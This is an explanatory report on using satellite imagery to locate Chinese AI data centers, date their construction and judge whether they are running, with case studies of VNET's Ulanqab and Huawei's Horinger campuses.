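# Satellite imagery as evidence of AI data center construction in China

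## What satellites can show about data centers, and why China is a hard case

Satellite images are among the few public sources on AI data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run artificial intelligence systems. Researchers outside China use them to find data centers there, date their construction, and estimate their electrical and computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such estimates for individual sites and explains how it makes them in *Methodology*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a comparable model to companies. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says the images could also help check compliance with future international agreements on AI.

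### What stands on the site

The main buildings are data halls, usually large and flat-roofed, which hold rows of server racks. A rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds chips close together so they can exchange data quickly. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips, use more than 100 kW on about half a square metre of floor.

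Practically all of that electricity turns into heat. Racks this dense produce too much heat for the large fans and air conditioners that cool an ordinary hall, so modern AI data centers use liquid. A coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, leaves the rack, and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the room. The heat then reaches the open air through one of two kinds of chiller, both of which work like refrigerators. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs outside to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to draw outside air over its refrigerant coils. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, but cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need open air, so builders put them on the roof or along the walls.

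AI data centers also need a large, uninterrupted supply of electricity. A substation near the halls lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States it is typically an open concrete yard full of transformers and cables, whereas Chinese substations often sit inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it. Rows of long, narrow boxes beside the halls hold backup generators, most of them diesel.

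None of these features is unique to data centers. Warehouses have big pale roofs and factories have substations, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together. But the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks grow denser.

### Three measures of size

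IT power is the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, measured in megawatts (MW). It excludes power used for cooling or lost in the electrical system. A hall with 1,000 racks that each draw 100 kW needs 100 MW of IT power.

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a hall with 100 MW of IT power needs 140 MW in total. Epoch AI assumes 1.4 unless it has better evidence, and 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon. The PUE figures that operators publish are averages based on energy used over a period, and they tend to be slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, have 15.1 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total power, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption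 is typically 60 to 80% of these capacities.

Chips differ so much that computing capacity needs its own unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so two sites with the same H100e may do quite different amounts of work.

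### Kinds of imagery

Most of the work relies on electro-optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight and looks like a photograph taken from above. The objects an analyst can count depend on the resolution, which is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The cooling towers at a Google site in Nebraska have fans 5.5 m across. Such a fan spans about 18 pixels at 30 cm resolution and 11 at 50 cm, but at 10 m it is smaller than a single pixel. Fans on air-cooled chillers are much smaller. One a metre wide would span three pixels at 30 cm and two at 50 cm, so counting them requires the 30 cm imagery. For vehicles, Pike's short 1997 guide *Resolution Comparison* rated 50 cm as only marginally adequate for identification, and 1 m as enough for recognition but not identification.

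| Imagery | What it resolves | How often | Who supplies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electro-optical, 30 cm | Single fans on cooling units | To order, cloud permitting; archives are irregular | Vantor, Airbus | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre |
| Electro-optical, 50 cm | Halls, generator rows, substations, cooling towers | To order, cloud permitting; archives are irregular | Vantor, Airbus, Planet | Within the same range |
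| Electro-optical, 10 m | Cleared land and large roofs | About every five days | Sentinel-2 satellites, through the European Copernicus service | Free |
| Thermal infrared | Warm roofs and equipment at 3.5 m; only broad warm areas at 80 m or more | To order at 3.5 m; roughly weekly from Landsat | SatVu at 3.5 m; the US Landsat satellites at 80 m or more | SatVu sells its images; Landsat is free |
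| Radar | Building outlines and changes on the ground, at night and through cloud | To order; every 6 to 12 days from Sentinel-1 | ICEYE, Umbra and Capella Space; Sentinel-1 satellites | Commercial images cost money; Sentinel-1 is free |

A single recent high-resolution electro-optical image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covering 100 square kilometres once would cost between $1,500 and tens of thousands of dollars, so only governments and well-funded companies are likely to watch a whole region at 30 cm resolution. To save money, analysts watch free Sentinel-2 images for large changes on the ground and buy a sharp image only once something has changed. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) explains how this technique, called tipping and cueing, is used for nuclear sites.

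Cost is a bigger obstacle than how often satellites pass overhead. By 2022, commercial satellites could observe a point in the northern hemisphere at 5 m resolution every six hours or less on average with optical sensors, and every two hours or less with radar. But not every opportunity to take an image produces one in an archive, and cloud or smoke can spoil optical images.

Thermal infrared imagery records emitted heat, so it might help distinguish a working data center from an idle one. SatVu, a commercial operator, launched its HotSat-2 satellite on March 30, 2026, and *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (SatNews, 2026) reported that commercial service began in late June. At 3.5 m per pixel, a hall 100 m long spans nearly 29 pixels but a large cooling-tower fan spans fewer than two, so the images are better suited to studying whole buildings than single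 machines. The Federation treats both thermal and radar imagery of data centers as subjects for future research. Neither yet has a published record on data centers comparable to that of ordinary photographs.

No commercial satellite sensor can detect the chips inside a finished data hall. Images taken before the roof goes on can help a little, because the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

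### Why China is harder than the United States

In the United States, analysts can usually check their reading of a satellite image against other evidence. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put these permits online. A permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often adds blueprints, an address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Utilities and developers publish figures too. For one campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, whose figures for power capacity ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

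Foreign researchers can find few comparable building and air-quality permits for Chinese sites. This limits them most when they try to predict future construction, because satellite images cannot show a building before construction starts. Chinese local governments announce some milestones, but an announcement that a building is complete does not list its generators.

Company accounts also provide little information. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, SemiAnalysis's introduction to its data on China, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note that the biggest tenant, TikTok's private parent ByteDance, files no 10-K, the annual report that the United States requires of listed companies. They estimate that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it, so knowing who owns a building may not help identify who computes there. Several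 of the largest landlords have never listed their shares either. GDS and VNET, the only two with a US listing, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. These figures come from a product that SemiAnalysis sells, and outsiders cannot check them building by building. The difficulty they describe is still real, as published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

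Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, and some Chinese websites and databases restrict access from abroad. Google's maps also sometimes show misaligned streets or blurred areas around the data centers in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing. Baidu, a Chinese service, often shows locations more accurately but may have little public information about the sites.

Construction is also fast. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW facility in under 12 months. A researcher who buys one sharp image a year could see bare ground in one image and a finished building in the next.

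Three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from Epoch AI's data, were Chinese. Globaia attributes the imbalance to what open sources can verify, and warns against reading the chart as a map of where the computers are.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

A search in China does have one advantage, which is that the government has said where it wants data centers to go. In February 2022 it launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a program to process data from the crowded east in inland regions with cooler weather and plentiful renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts it as the fourth of China's national transfer projects, after those for water, electricity and gas. Four of the program's eight hubs are in or near large urban areas in the east and south-west: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing.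 The others are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Within the hubs, the government designated ten clusters for construction.

The clusters differ considerably in how easy they are to search. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, a survey with data from 2024, contrasts sites close to existing cities, such as Zhangjiakou and Shaoguan, with remote ones, such as Zhongwei in Ningxia and Qingyang in Gansu. A large new campus on open land is easy to see at 10 m resolution, but a small data center inside an existing city building may not be visible at all. Some data centers are also outside the official boundaries. Chindata, a major landlord, built a very large facility near Datong in Shanxi, a province not on the programme's list.

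Investment is still flowing inland, and by September 2026 Inner Mongolia had signed around $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But a large new building is weak evidence of AI work. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding, reported in 2025, that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters used only 34 to 41% of their racks, and that many data centers in western China stored data instead of computing with it. Local officials had rewarded construction, but in Zhongwei builders now receive the reward only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

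*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in the Horinger cluster building by building. The campus belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and lies in the Horinger New Area near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, on the site of demolished villages. It has three zones, West, South and North, each with nearly identical three-storey buildings.

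### The chain of inference

Drawing a conclusion about Chinese AI from an image of such a campus takes a series of inferences, most of which depend on earlier ones.

1. A structure exists. For anything as big as a data hall, a free 10 m image settles the matter.
2. The structure is a data center. This takes sharper images, which show the equipment around the building, and often a news report or company notice to confirm the location.
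3. It runs. A finished building can wait months for its servers, and the outward signs of operation are small and brief. Sharp images are also few: Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record that follows the campus from October 2023 to August 2026, lists seven high-resolution images.
4. It has so much power. Analysts estimate this mainly from the number and size of the cooling units, with a model of how much heat each can remove.
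5. It holds certain chips. Here the image has nothing direct to offer. Analysts work from the date of opening, the owner, and the chips that the owner could have obtained by then.
6. Someone uses the chips for a purpose. Training a new model and answering users' questions can take place in the same hall, and rental agreements are often secret.
7. The site is protected in a certain way. Walls and gates are visible from above. Staff vetting, network defences and software protections are not.

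Certainty falls with each step along the chain. If each of the first five statements had a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, all five together would have a 59% chance. The 90% is only illustrative, and the real odds vary from site to site, but this is how an analyst can be almost sure that a building exists and quite unsure about the chips inside. Errors in quantities also carry forward. If an estimate of IT power is double the true figure, any chip count based on it will be doubled too. Protection is a partial exception, because a fence is visible whether or not anyone knows what the building holds, but a fence is only a small part of a facility's security.

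Researchers disagree about whether satellite images can be used to estimate a data center's power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are all difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation agrees that nobody can observe chips from orbit, but it considers broad estimates of power capacity possible if the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly.

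## Finding and identifying a data center in China

Most searches for a Chinese data center begin with a written lead. Epoch AI finds its sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, other organisations' databases, social media posts and its earlier list of large AI chip clusters. In China, local-government notices and tender documents provide further leads. An analyst then works out the site's approximate location, looks for construction in free satellite images, and buys a high-resolution image to see what has been built.

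### From a lead to a building

A lead typically names a company and a place, and the difficulty of the search depends largely on the size of that place. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia is a prefecture-level city, an administrative area that includes the towns and countryside around an urban center. It covers about 54,000 square kilometres. Photographing all of it once would cost about $800,000, even at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists gives for commercial images. If the lead names a county or an industrial park, the search costs much less.

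Free Sentinel-2 images narrow the area further. A hall 200 m long spans 20 pixels at 10 m resolution, and the cleared ground around a new campus spans many more. The analyst compares images from before and after the reported start of work and marks the places where grass or fields have turned into bare soil. New warehouses, factories and solar farms also leave bare soil during construction, so the marked places are only candidates. Sharper images then show whether any candidate has a data center's cooling units, generators and substation. If the images don't identify the site, Epoch AI goes back to written sources and uses AI tools to look for a more precise address.

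Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* identifies one campus by combining company statements, which give the landlord and intended use, with satellite images, which establish the location and show the cooling equipment. VNET, a Chinese data center landlord, announced a signing ceremony with the Ulanqab city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, an investment company. It has also described the campus as oriented towards large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Satellite images show that builders began clearing the eastern part of the site at about the same time as the announcement, in late March 2024. An image from February 2025 shows five buildings under construction, with chillers already in place although no roof was complete. Epoch AI lists four sharp images of the campus. It names ByteDance as the tenant but marks this as speculative.

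Matching an announcement to a patch of cleared land is weaker evidence where several companies build near each other. In Ulanqab, Sinocities also lists data centers of Apple, Huawei, the video company Kuaishou and others. If two companies had broken ground in the same spring, an analyst could not have used the date alone to tell which site was whose. Ownership also affects how many data centers an analyst counts. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator.

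### What Chinese documents add

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 facilities through a nationwide document search. Strider is a private intelligence firm, and SCSP is an American policy organisation that promotes US competitiveness in technology. Strider looked for facilities that Chinese sources describe as an "intelligence computing center" (智算中心) or a "supercomputing center" (超算中心). It kept those that had a Chinese owner and that authoritative Chinese sources linked to machine learning or similar work. It recorded each facility's name, address, status, dates, computing capacity and main companies wherever the sources gave them. Satellite images could have supplied only some of the dates and a rough idea of the status.

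Some of these sites would be nearly impossible to find from above. One lies 30 m under the sea off Lingshui, in the southern island province of Hainan. Another is in an industrial park in Chengdu, where an analyst might pick out the building but could not learn from the imagery who set it up. Strider and SCSP report that three companies, including Huawei, set up the center and that it runs on Chinese-made processors.

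Documents can also reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, Bloomberg reporters examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centers in the desert. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* places most of the projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two western regions outside the eight hubs of Eastern Data, Western Compute. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, with about 70% of them at one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. US export rules restrict the sale of these chips to China, so an approved plan is poor evidence that they were delivered, but it is much more useful for deciding where to point a satellite.

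C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, also found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents about data center projects from 2024 and 2025. Hanso, writing for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, used Chinese sources to identify a project in Shuanghe, a city in Xinjiang about 50 km from Kazakhstan. The planned building covers 12,000 square metres, or about 120 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. It would be visible, but easy to overlook in a region as large as Xinjiang without the name of the city.

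Hanso also includes a table of the hubs or clusters in which each of 29 companies and institutions has invested. The table helps an analyst who knows the company but not the location. For example, it lists Huawei in Wuhu, Horinger and Guizhou, and Alibaba in Zhangjiakou. But it lists VNET, under its older name 21Vianet, only in Zhangjiakou, so an analyst who relied on it would not have looked for VNET's campus in Ulanqab.

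Some companies and places have more than one English name, which complicates searches. Chindata appears in some English texts as Qinhuai Data, and Ulanqab also appears as Wulanchabu. Searching in Chinese characters avoids most of these variants.

The main weakness of the documents is that officials and companies announce projects they have not built. Construction had not started on some of the projects Sinocities mapped. In Strider's data, 101 of the 207 centers were only announced, and the other 106 included any center with at least one working phase. Images show a project's progress much better. In August 2026, Epoch AI could see that the third building in the West Zone of Huawei's Horinger campus did not yet exist. Epoch AI also mentions a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but treats this as unconfirmed.

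### Maps and coordinates

To use an address from a Chinese document, an analyst has to find the same point on a satellite image. This is harder in China because public maps of the mainland must use an official coordinate system, GCJ-02, which deliberately shifts positions away from the GPS coordinates used with satellite images. The shift varies by location and is usually a few hundred metres. Baidu adds a second shift. Google Maps draws Chinese streets in GCJ-02 but lays them over satellite images that follow GPS coordinates, so a road can appear to run through a building.

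*Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN* (Berka, John and Flores Soto, 2026) describes these problems in mapping the Zhangjiakou cluster for an architecture project at ETH Zurich. Google's and Baidu's maps disagreed, and some roads on Google Maps crossed data center sites. The paper doesn't name a cause, but the official shift would have this effect.

An error of 300 m spans 30 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and is longer than many data halls. It hardly matters on empty grassland, where there is only one large building to find. It matters more in Huailai, a county in Zhangjiakou close to Beijing, where Tencent, Chindata and several other companies have or are building data centers. A pin copied from Baidu onto a satellite image could land on another company's site there. Free software can reverse most of the shift. An analyst can also ignore the coordinates and match road junctions and building outlines by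 eye.

Berka and his co-authors also found blurred images over some data centers. The blur may be deliberate, or the map service may have no sharp image of the area. Either way, an analyst can often use an image bought directly from a satellite operator instead, or Sentinel-2 imagery if 10 m resolution is enough.

The date of an image matters as much as its sharpness, and an old image is harder to notice than a blurry one because it looks normal. The Federation illustrates a Chinese data hall with a Google image, taken on November 7, 2024, of an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, another county in Zhangjiakou. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* reports that three buildings had what look like fully installed new chillers by September 2025. An analyst using the earlier image would have missed them.

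Berka and colleagues combined satellite images with policy documents and checked sites by hand across several map services. They placed the main campuses in Zhangbei, Huailai and Xuanhua. Their report includes photographs taken on the ground in 2024 at Alibaba, Chindata and Hoyinn facilities, which can confirm an operator's name. This is seldom possible from overhead images.

The locations are more reliable than the totals calculated from them. The cluster has an estimated 550,000 square metres of data center floor, 55 times as much as a Swiss data center with 40 MW of IT power. Multiplying 40 MW by 55 gives 2,200 MW, but the reported total is 121,000 MW, the result of multiplying by 55 twice.

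### Telling a data center from other buildings

Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In a sharp image, cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, such as the 24 on each chiller at the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas. The boxes that hold backup generators have no fans on top, and a sharp image may show their exhaust stacks.

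Chinese sites can differ from this pattern. At Horinger, Huawei's generators stand in an enclosure in front of the hall, so an analyst who expects a row of separate boxes may not recognise them at first. Substations differ more, because many in China are indoors. According to the Federation, an indoor substation may hold compact gas-insulated equipment, or its walls may be there to reduce noise. From above, it can look like a workshop or a small warehouse.

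The power lines are then the best clue. At Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, Epoch AI could see a large substation connected to transmission lines. But cables sometimes run underground, and a substation beside a data hall may serve someone else. A substation is therefore weaker evidence in China than in the United States, and identification has to rely more on the cooling equipment.

**Warehouses** are the easiest look-alikes to rule out. The Federation's rule is that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A refrigerated warehouse has cooling units, like a data center, but it also needs loading docks, and a data center has little use for a long row of them.

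**Factories** are harder to tell from data centers because many have cooling towers and a substation, and some also have generators. But most factories take in materials and ship goods, so they tend to have storage yards, tanks, chimneys or busy loading areas. Chip factories are probably the hardest to tell apart because they have large, clean-looking halls, heavy cooling and a strong need for reliable power. An analyst may need a company notice to be sure.

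**Cryptocurrency mines**, which use rows of computers to earn digital currency, can draw as much electricity as an AI data center, so a large electrical load is not enough to identify an AI site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, cites a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

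Backup generators may help distinguish a data center from a cryptocurrency mine. An outage loses a miner only the income for that time, while a cloud company also lets down its customers, so a mine has less reason to pay for generators. This inference is reasonable but untested, and it is becoming less useful because Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity far below their peak power. In China, the date construction began is more useful. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and although some miners carried on, a large campus begun openly in 2024 is unlikely to be a mine.

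Ordinary data centers share all three features with AI data centers, so the analyst has to judge how much cooling there is for the size of the building. At Horinger, builders began clearing land for all three zones at the same time, so the start date alone would not have distinguished them. Epoch AI found cooling capacity typical of AI work in the West and South zones but not in the North Zone.

Operators can also convert an ordinary data center into an AI data center. Epoch AI describes the work at Zhangbei partly as an upgrade with new chillers. An analyst who looked only for newly cleared land in 10 m images could miss such a conversion, even at a known campus.

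### What a news-led search leaves out

A search that starts with news tends to find projects that someone wanted to publicise. Epoch AI expects to miss data centers that no report, rumour or database mentions. It is less worried about missing very large ones, but warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

In China, such a search probably favors state-backed projects in the official hubs, because local officials hold ceremonies for these projects and announce how much investment they have attracted. A company that rents a few halls in an existing city building has much less reason to publicize it, and a company with restricted chips has a reason to stay quiet. Strider and SCSP could not have found such sites except by chance, because their list includes only centers publicly announced before March 2025. Their two search terms could also exclude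 a campus whose owner calls it a cloud base or a big data park, even if its halls are full of AI chips.

A list of every announced data center will also include some that are never built. Researchers can remove these by checking satellite images of each announced site, but this won't find unannounced data centers.

### Searching from images alone

Analysts would have to find unannounced sites by searching satellite images, which the Federation doubts is feasible. Data centers vary a good deal, and the buildings may be too generic for an analyst to recognise without already knowing the location. Recent sharp images are also harder to obtain than old ones. The Federation therefore recommends satellite images mainly for following construction at known sites.

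Epoch AI has had some success recognising sites by a company's building style. Its researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but did not know where. They scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center they had identified in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they were looking for part of a Meta data center in a business park when they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

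These cases are compatible with the Federation's view, because both searches covered small areas. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database and knew its methods. In Mississippi the researchers already knew the company and the county, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and in Ohio they were searching a single business park. The disagreement is mostly about how small the area has to be before building style becomes useful, and nobody has measured that for China. Searching Huailai County for another Chindata building would be much like the Mississippi search, but searching all of Inner Mongolia, which covers more than a million square kilometres, would be a much larger task.

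Building style may help identify some Chinese companies' data centers. Huawei repeats its designs, and Epoch AI considers a building on the company's Wuhu campus similar enough to one at Horinger to help predict when the Horinger building will open. But Citizen Digital's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* describes Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, as a town-like complex with a unique design, so an analyst who had learned Huawei's style at Horinger would not recognise it. Style is also less informative where companies rent, because a familiar roof may identify Chindata as the landlord but not ByteDance as the tenant.

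### Automated detection

Software could in principle search areas too large for a person to search, but in 2026 the Federation described automated detection of data centers as still "primarily conceptual". Developers would need a large set of training images, and the software would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, which is difficult even for people.

Earlier efforts to map wind and solar power show how much work a worldwide search takes. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) uses high-resolution images to map commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide, with construction dates going back to October 2017. One earlier mapping effort processed 550 terabytes of images, using a million CPU hours and 20,000 GPU hours. People also had to label many training examples and remove false positives. Solar farms and wind turbines are easier to find than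 data centers because they are far more numerous and look much the same everywhere. Epoch AI's database has only about a hundred data centers to learn from, most of them American.

The tools available by 2026 mostly start from a known site. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov looked for a sudden loss of greenery in Sentinel-2 images and found a detectable start of construction at 19 American sites. The method would probably work less well in the deserts of Xinjiang, which have little vegetation. The satellite image company Vantor (2026) offers object detection that helps customers judge whether a construction site is active or stalled. Its competitor Planet has demonstrated an AI agent that collects images and public information on a data center in Tennessee when a user asks about it. None of this measures how often software would find a data center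 without being told where to look.

Two other tools come closer to an open search. Earth Genome's *Embeddings for all* describes a system that reduces each small patch of the Earth's surface to a list of 384 numbers. Patches that look alike have similar lists, so a user can pick one place and search for similar ones anywhere in the world. An analyst could try this with Horinger, but the results might include many factories. Public-health researchers have trained software to find cooling towers in aerial images, because the towers can spread Legionnaires' disease. That would help with one of the three identifying features, though many other buildings have cooling towers.

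Because AI data centers are rare, even a fairly accurate program can flag more ordinary buildings than data centers. Suppose, for illustration, that a program examines 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 200 are AI data centers. If it recognises 90% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it will flag 180 data centers and 998 other buildings, so only about 15% of the flagged buildings will be data centers. Checking all 1,178 with sharp images, at an assumed $500 each, would cost nearly $600,000. Limiting the search to the official clusters would remove many of the false positives, but it would also leave out places such as Yiwu County.

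## Dating construction and telling whether a building is running

An analyst who has found a campus can use older images to work out when each part was built. It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running, because most of the remaining work happens indoors.

### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, ending with commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before the building enters service. Epoch AI uses free Sentinel-2 images to date clearing, new buildings and roofs, and images at 30 cm resolution to examine the cooling equipment. The other entries in the table follow from the size of the objects.

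| Stage | What changes from above | Imagery that can date it |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare soil replaces grass or fields | Sentinel-2, 10 m |
| Laying out the halls | Building outlines and access roads appear | Sentinel-2 for the largest outlines, otherwise 50 cm |
| Foundations | Concrete covers the soil | 50 cm |
| Steel frame | Thin beams appear, with their shadows | 30 to 50 cm |
| Roof | A large, even surface covers the frame | Sentinel-2, 10 m |
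| Wall cladding | Very little, unless the satellite looks from an angle | 30 to 50 cm |
| Cooling, generators and substation | Rows of boxes appear on or beside the hall | 50 cm, or 30 cm for single fans |
| Commissioning | Fans turn, and vapor or heat may appear | 30 cm or thermal infrared |

Analysts need at least two images to date a construction stage, which began at some point between the last image without it and the first image that shows it. Sentinel-2 passes every few days, so in clear weather an analyst can date the start of land clearing to within a week or two. Dating cooling equipment requires sharper images, which may be months apart, so those dates are much less precise.

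The order of the stages also varies. At VNET's Ulanqab campus, builders installed the chillers before finishing the roofs, so a finished roof there means the outside work is nearly done. At a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, builders put up the shell quickly and installed the chillers last.

Cleared land is a better guide to whether a project will go ahead than to when it will finish. By March 2026, SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of energy projects and data centers, had seen land cleared for American projects totaling 136 GW. Only one of them, a 150 MW solar farm, had been cancelled, according to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026). Many of the others were unfinished and could still fail. Builders can also pause work, as they did in January 2025 on the second phase of a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin.

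### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

At Ulanqab, the construction dates come from images, but the dates of operation depend on an assumption. Builders started clearing land for the eastern group in March 2024 and had started all five of its buildings by February 2025. Epoch AI dates the completion of Building 1's structure to April 2025. By August, Buildings 2 and 5 were also structurally complete, and Buildings 3 and 4 were getting their final roofs. Work had started on nine buildings in all by then. Building 4 was complete in September.

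Epoch AI treats Building 1 as running from July 1, 2025, Buildings 2 and 5 from November 1, and Building 4 from December 1. It gives no date for Building 3, although the roofs of Buildings 3 and 4 were being built at the same time.

Epoch AI calculated each of these dates by adding three months to the month in which the structure was complete, to allow for fit-out, when workers install and connect the servers. None of the dates comes from a sign of operation. In its entry for March 5, 2026, Epoch AI describes all four buildings as operational but mentions no turning fans, vapor or other sign that they were running.

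Epoch AI allows more time for American campuses. In a comparison of several, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For a Texas campus that Oracle will equip for OpenAI, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to the completion dates in state filings. A shorter allowance may suit China, where construction is faster, but it changes the timeline considerably. The table applies all three allowances to the Ulanqab buildings, counting from the first day of the month in which each structure was complete.

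| Building | Structure complete | Running after 3 months | After 150 days | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 2025 | Late August 2025 | October 2025 |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | Late December 2025 | February 2026 |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 2025 | Late January 2026 | March 2026 |

With the three-month allowance, four buildings count as running on December 1, 2025. With either of the longer allowances, only Building 1 does, and Epoch AI's estimate of IT power for that date would fall from 221 MW to 38 MW. By March 5, 2026, all three allowances give four running buildings, so the choice of allowance affects estimates of the site's history much more than estimates of its present state. These estimates all assume that the servers arrived, which the images cannot confirm.

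The western group, Buildings 6 to 9, has gone up more slowly. Builders cleared the land in late 2024, but none of the four buildings was structurally complete by mid-2026. In an image from May 6, 2026, Building 9 has all its chillers and lacks only its roof. Epoch AI expects Building 9 to be running by the end of 2026, two years after the land was cleared.

Epoch AI's general figures for construction time at the campus are shorter than its dates imply. It writes that the eastern buildings took roughly a year each from clearing to operation, but its dates give 15 months for Building 1 and 19 months for Building 2. It also gives about two years for each western building, but does not expect all nine buildings to be running until late 2027 or early 2028, about three years after the western land was cleared.

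As of December 5, 2026, the latest sharp image Epoch AI listed was from May 6, so its record cannot show whether Building 9 now has a roof. Chinese news photographs might help. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) includes a drone photograph of a VNET center in Ulanqab from September 10. The caption does not name the building, but an analyst could compare the roofs in the photograph with those in the May image. VNET probably has more to build. Work on the foundations of Buildings 10 and 11 had started by March, and Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026) gives the planned IT capacity of VNET's projects in the city as about 1.3 GW, nearly twice what Epoch AI projects for the first nine buildings.

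### Signs that equipment is running

Cooling equipment that is running sometimes leaves traces in a sharp image.

Cooling towers release warm, very humid air. When this air meets colder air, some of the water vapor condenses into droplets and forms a white plume. A plume is good evidence that warm water is flowing through the tower. The lack of a plume is weaker evidence that the tower is idle, because the vapor may not condense on a warm, dry day. Plumes don't help at sites that rely on air-cooled chillers, which do not normally evaporate water.

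Turning fans can show up in satellite images as patches of false color. Many satellites record red, green and blue light with separate rows of detectors, and each row passes over the same spot a fraction of a second after the one before. Software then lines up the three pictures using the ground, but the fan blades have moved between pictures, so their colors don't match.

These satellites usually record color about four times more coarsely than brightness, so each color pixel in a 30 cm image covers about 1.2 m. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 m across spans more than four of these pixels, but a chiller fan 1 m wide does not fill one. Colored ghosts are therefore much more likely to show up on cooling towers than on air-cooled chillers.

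A running chiller blows warm air up through its fan openings, which melts any snow there, so snow that stays in an opening suggests an idle fan. This check works only soon after a snowfall.

Parked cars are the weakest sign that a building is running. The Federation points out that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and construction workers park cars too.

Epoch AI has used vapor, colored ghosts and cars to judge the buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus.

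| Date | Building | Evidence | Epoch AI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | 1 (West Zone) | Complete structure; colored ghosts on some cooling-tower fans | Running |
| March 5, 2026 | 1 (West Zone) | Apparent vapor above some cooling towers | Still running |
| March 5, 2026 | 4 (South Zone) | Cooling towers in place; no vapor; a crane over the building | Not yet at full capacity |
| May 12, 2026 | 4 (South Zone) | Complete structure; colored ghosts on some fans; cars in front | Running |
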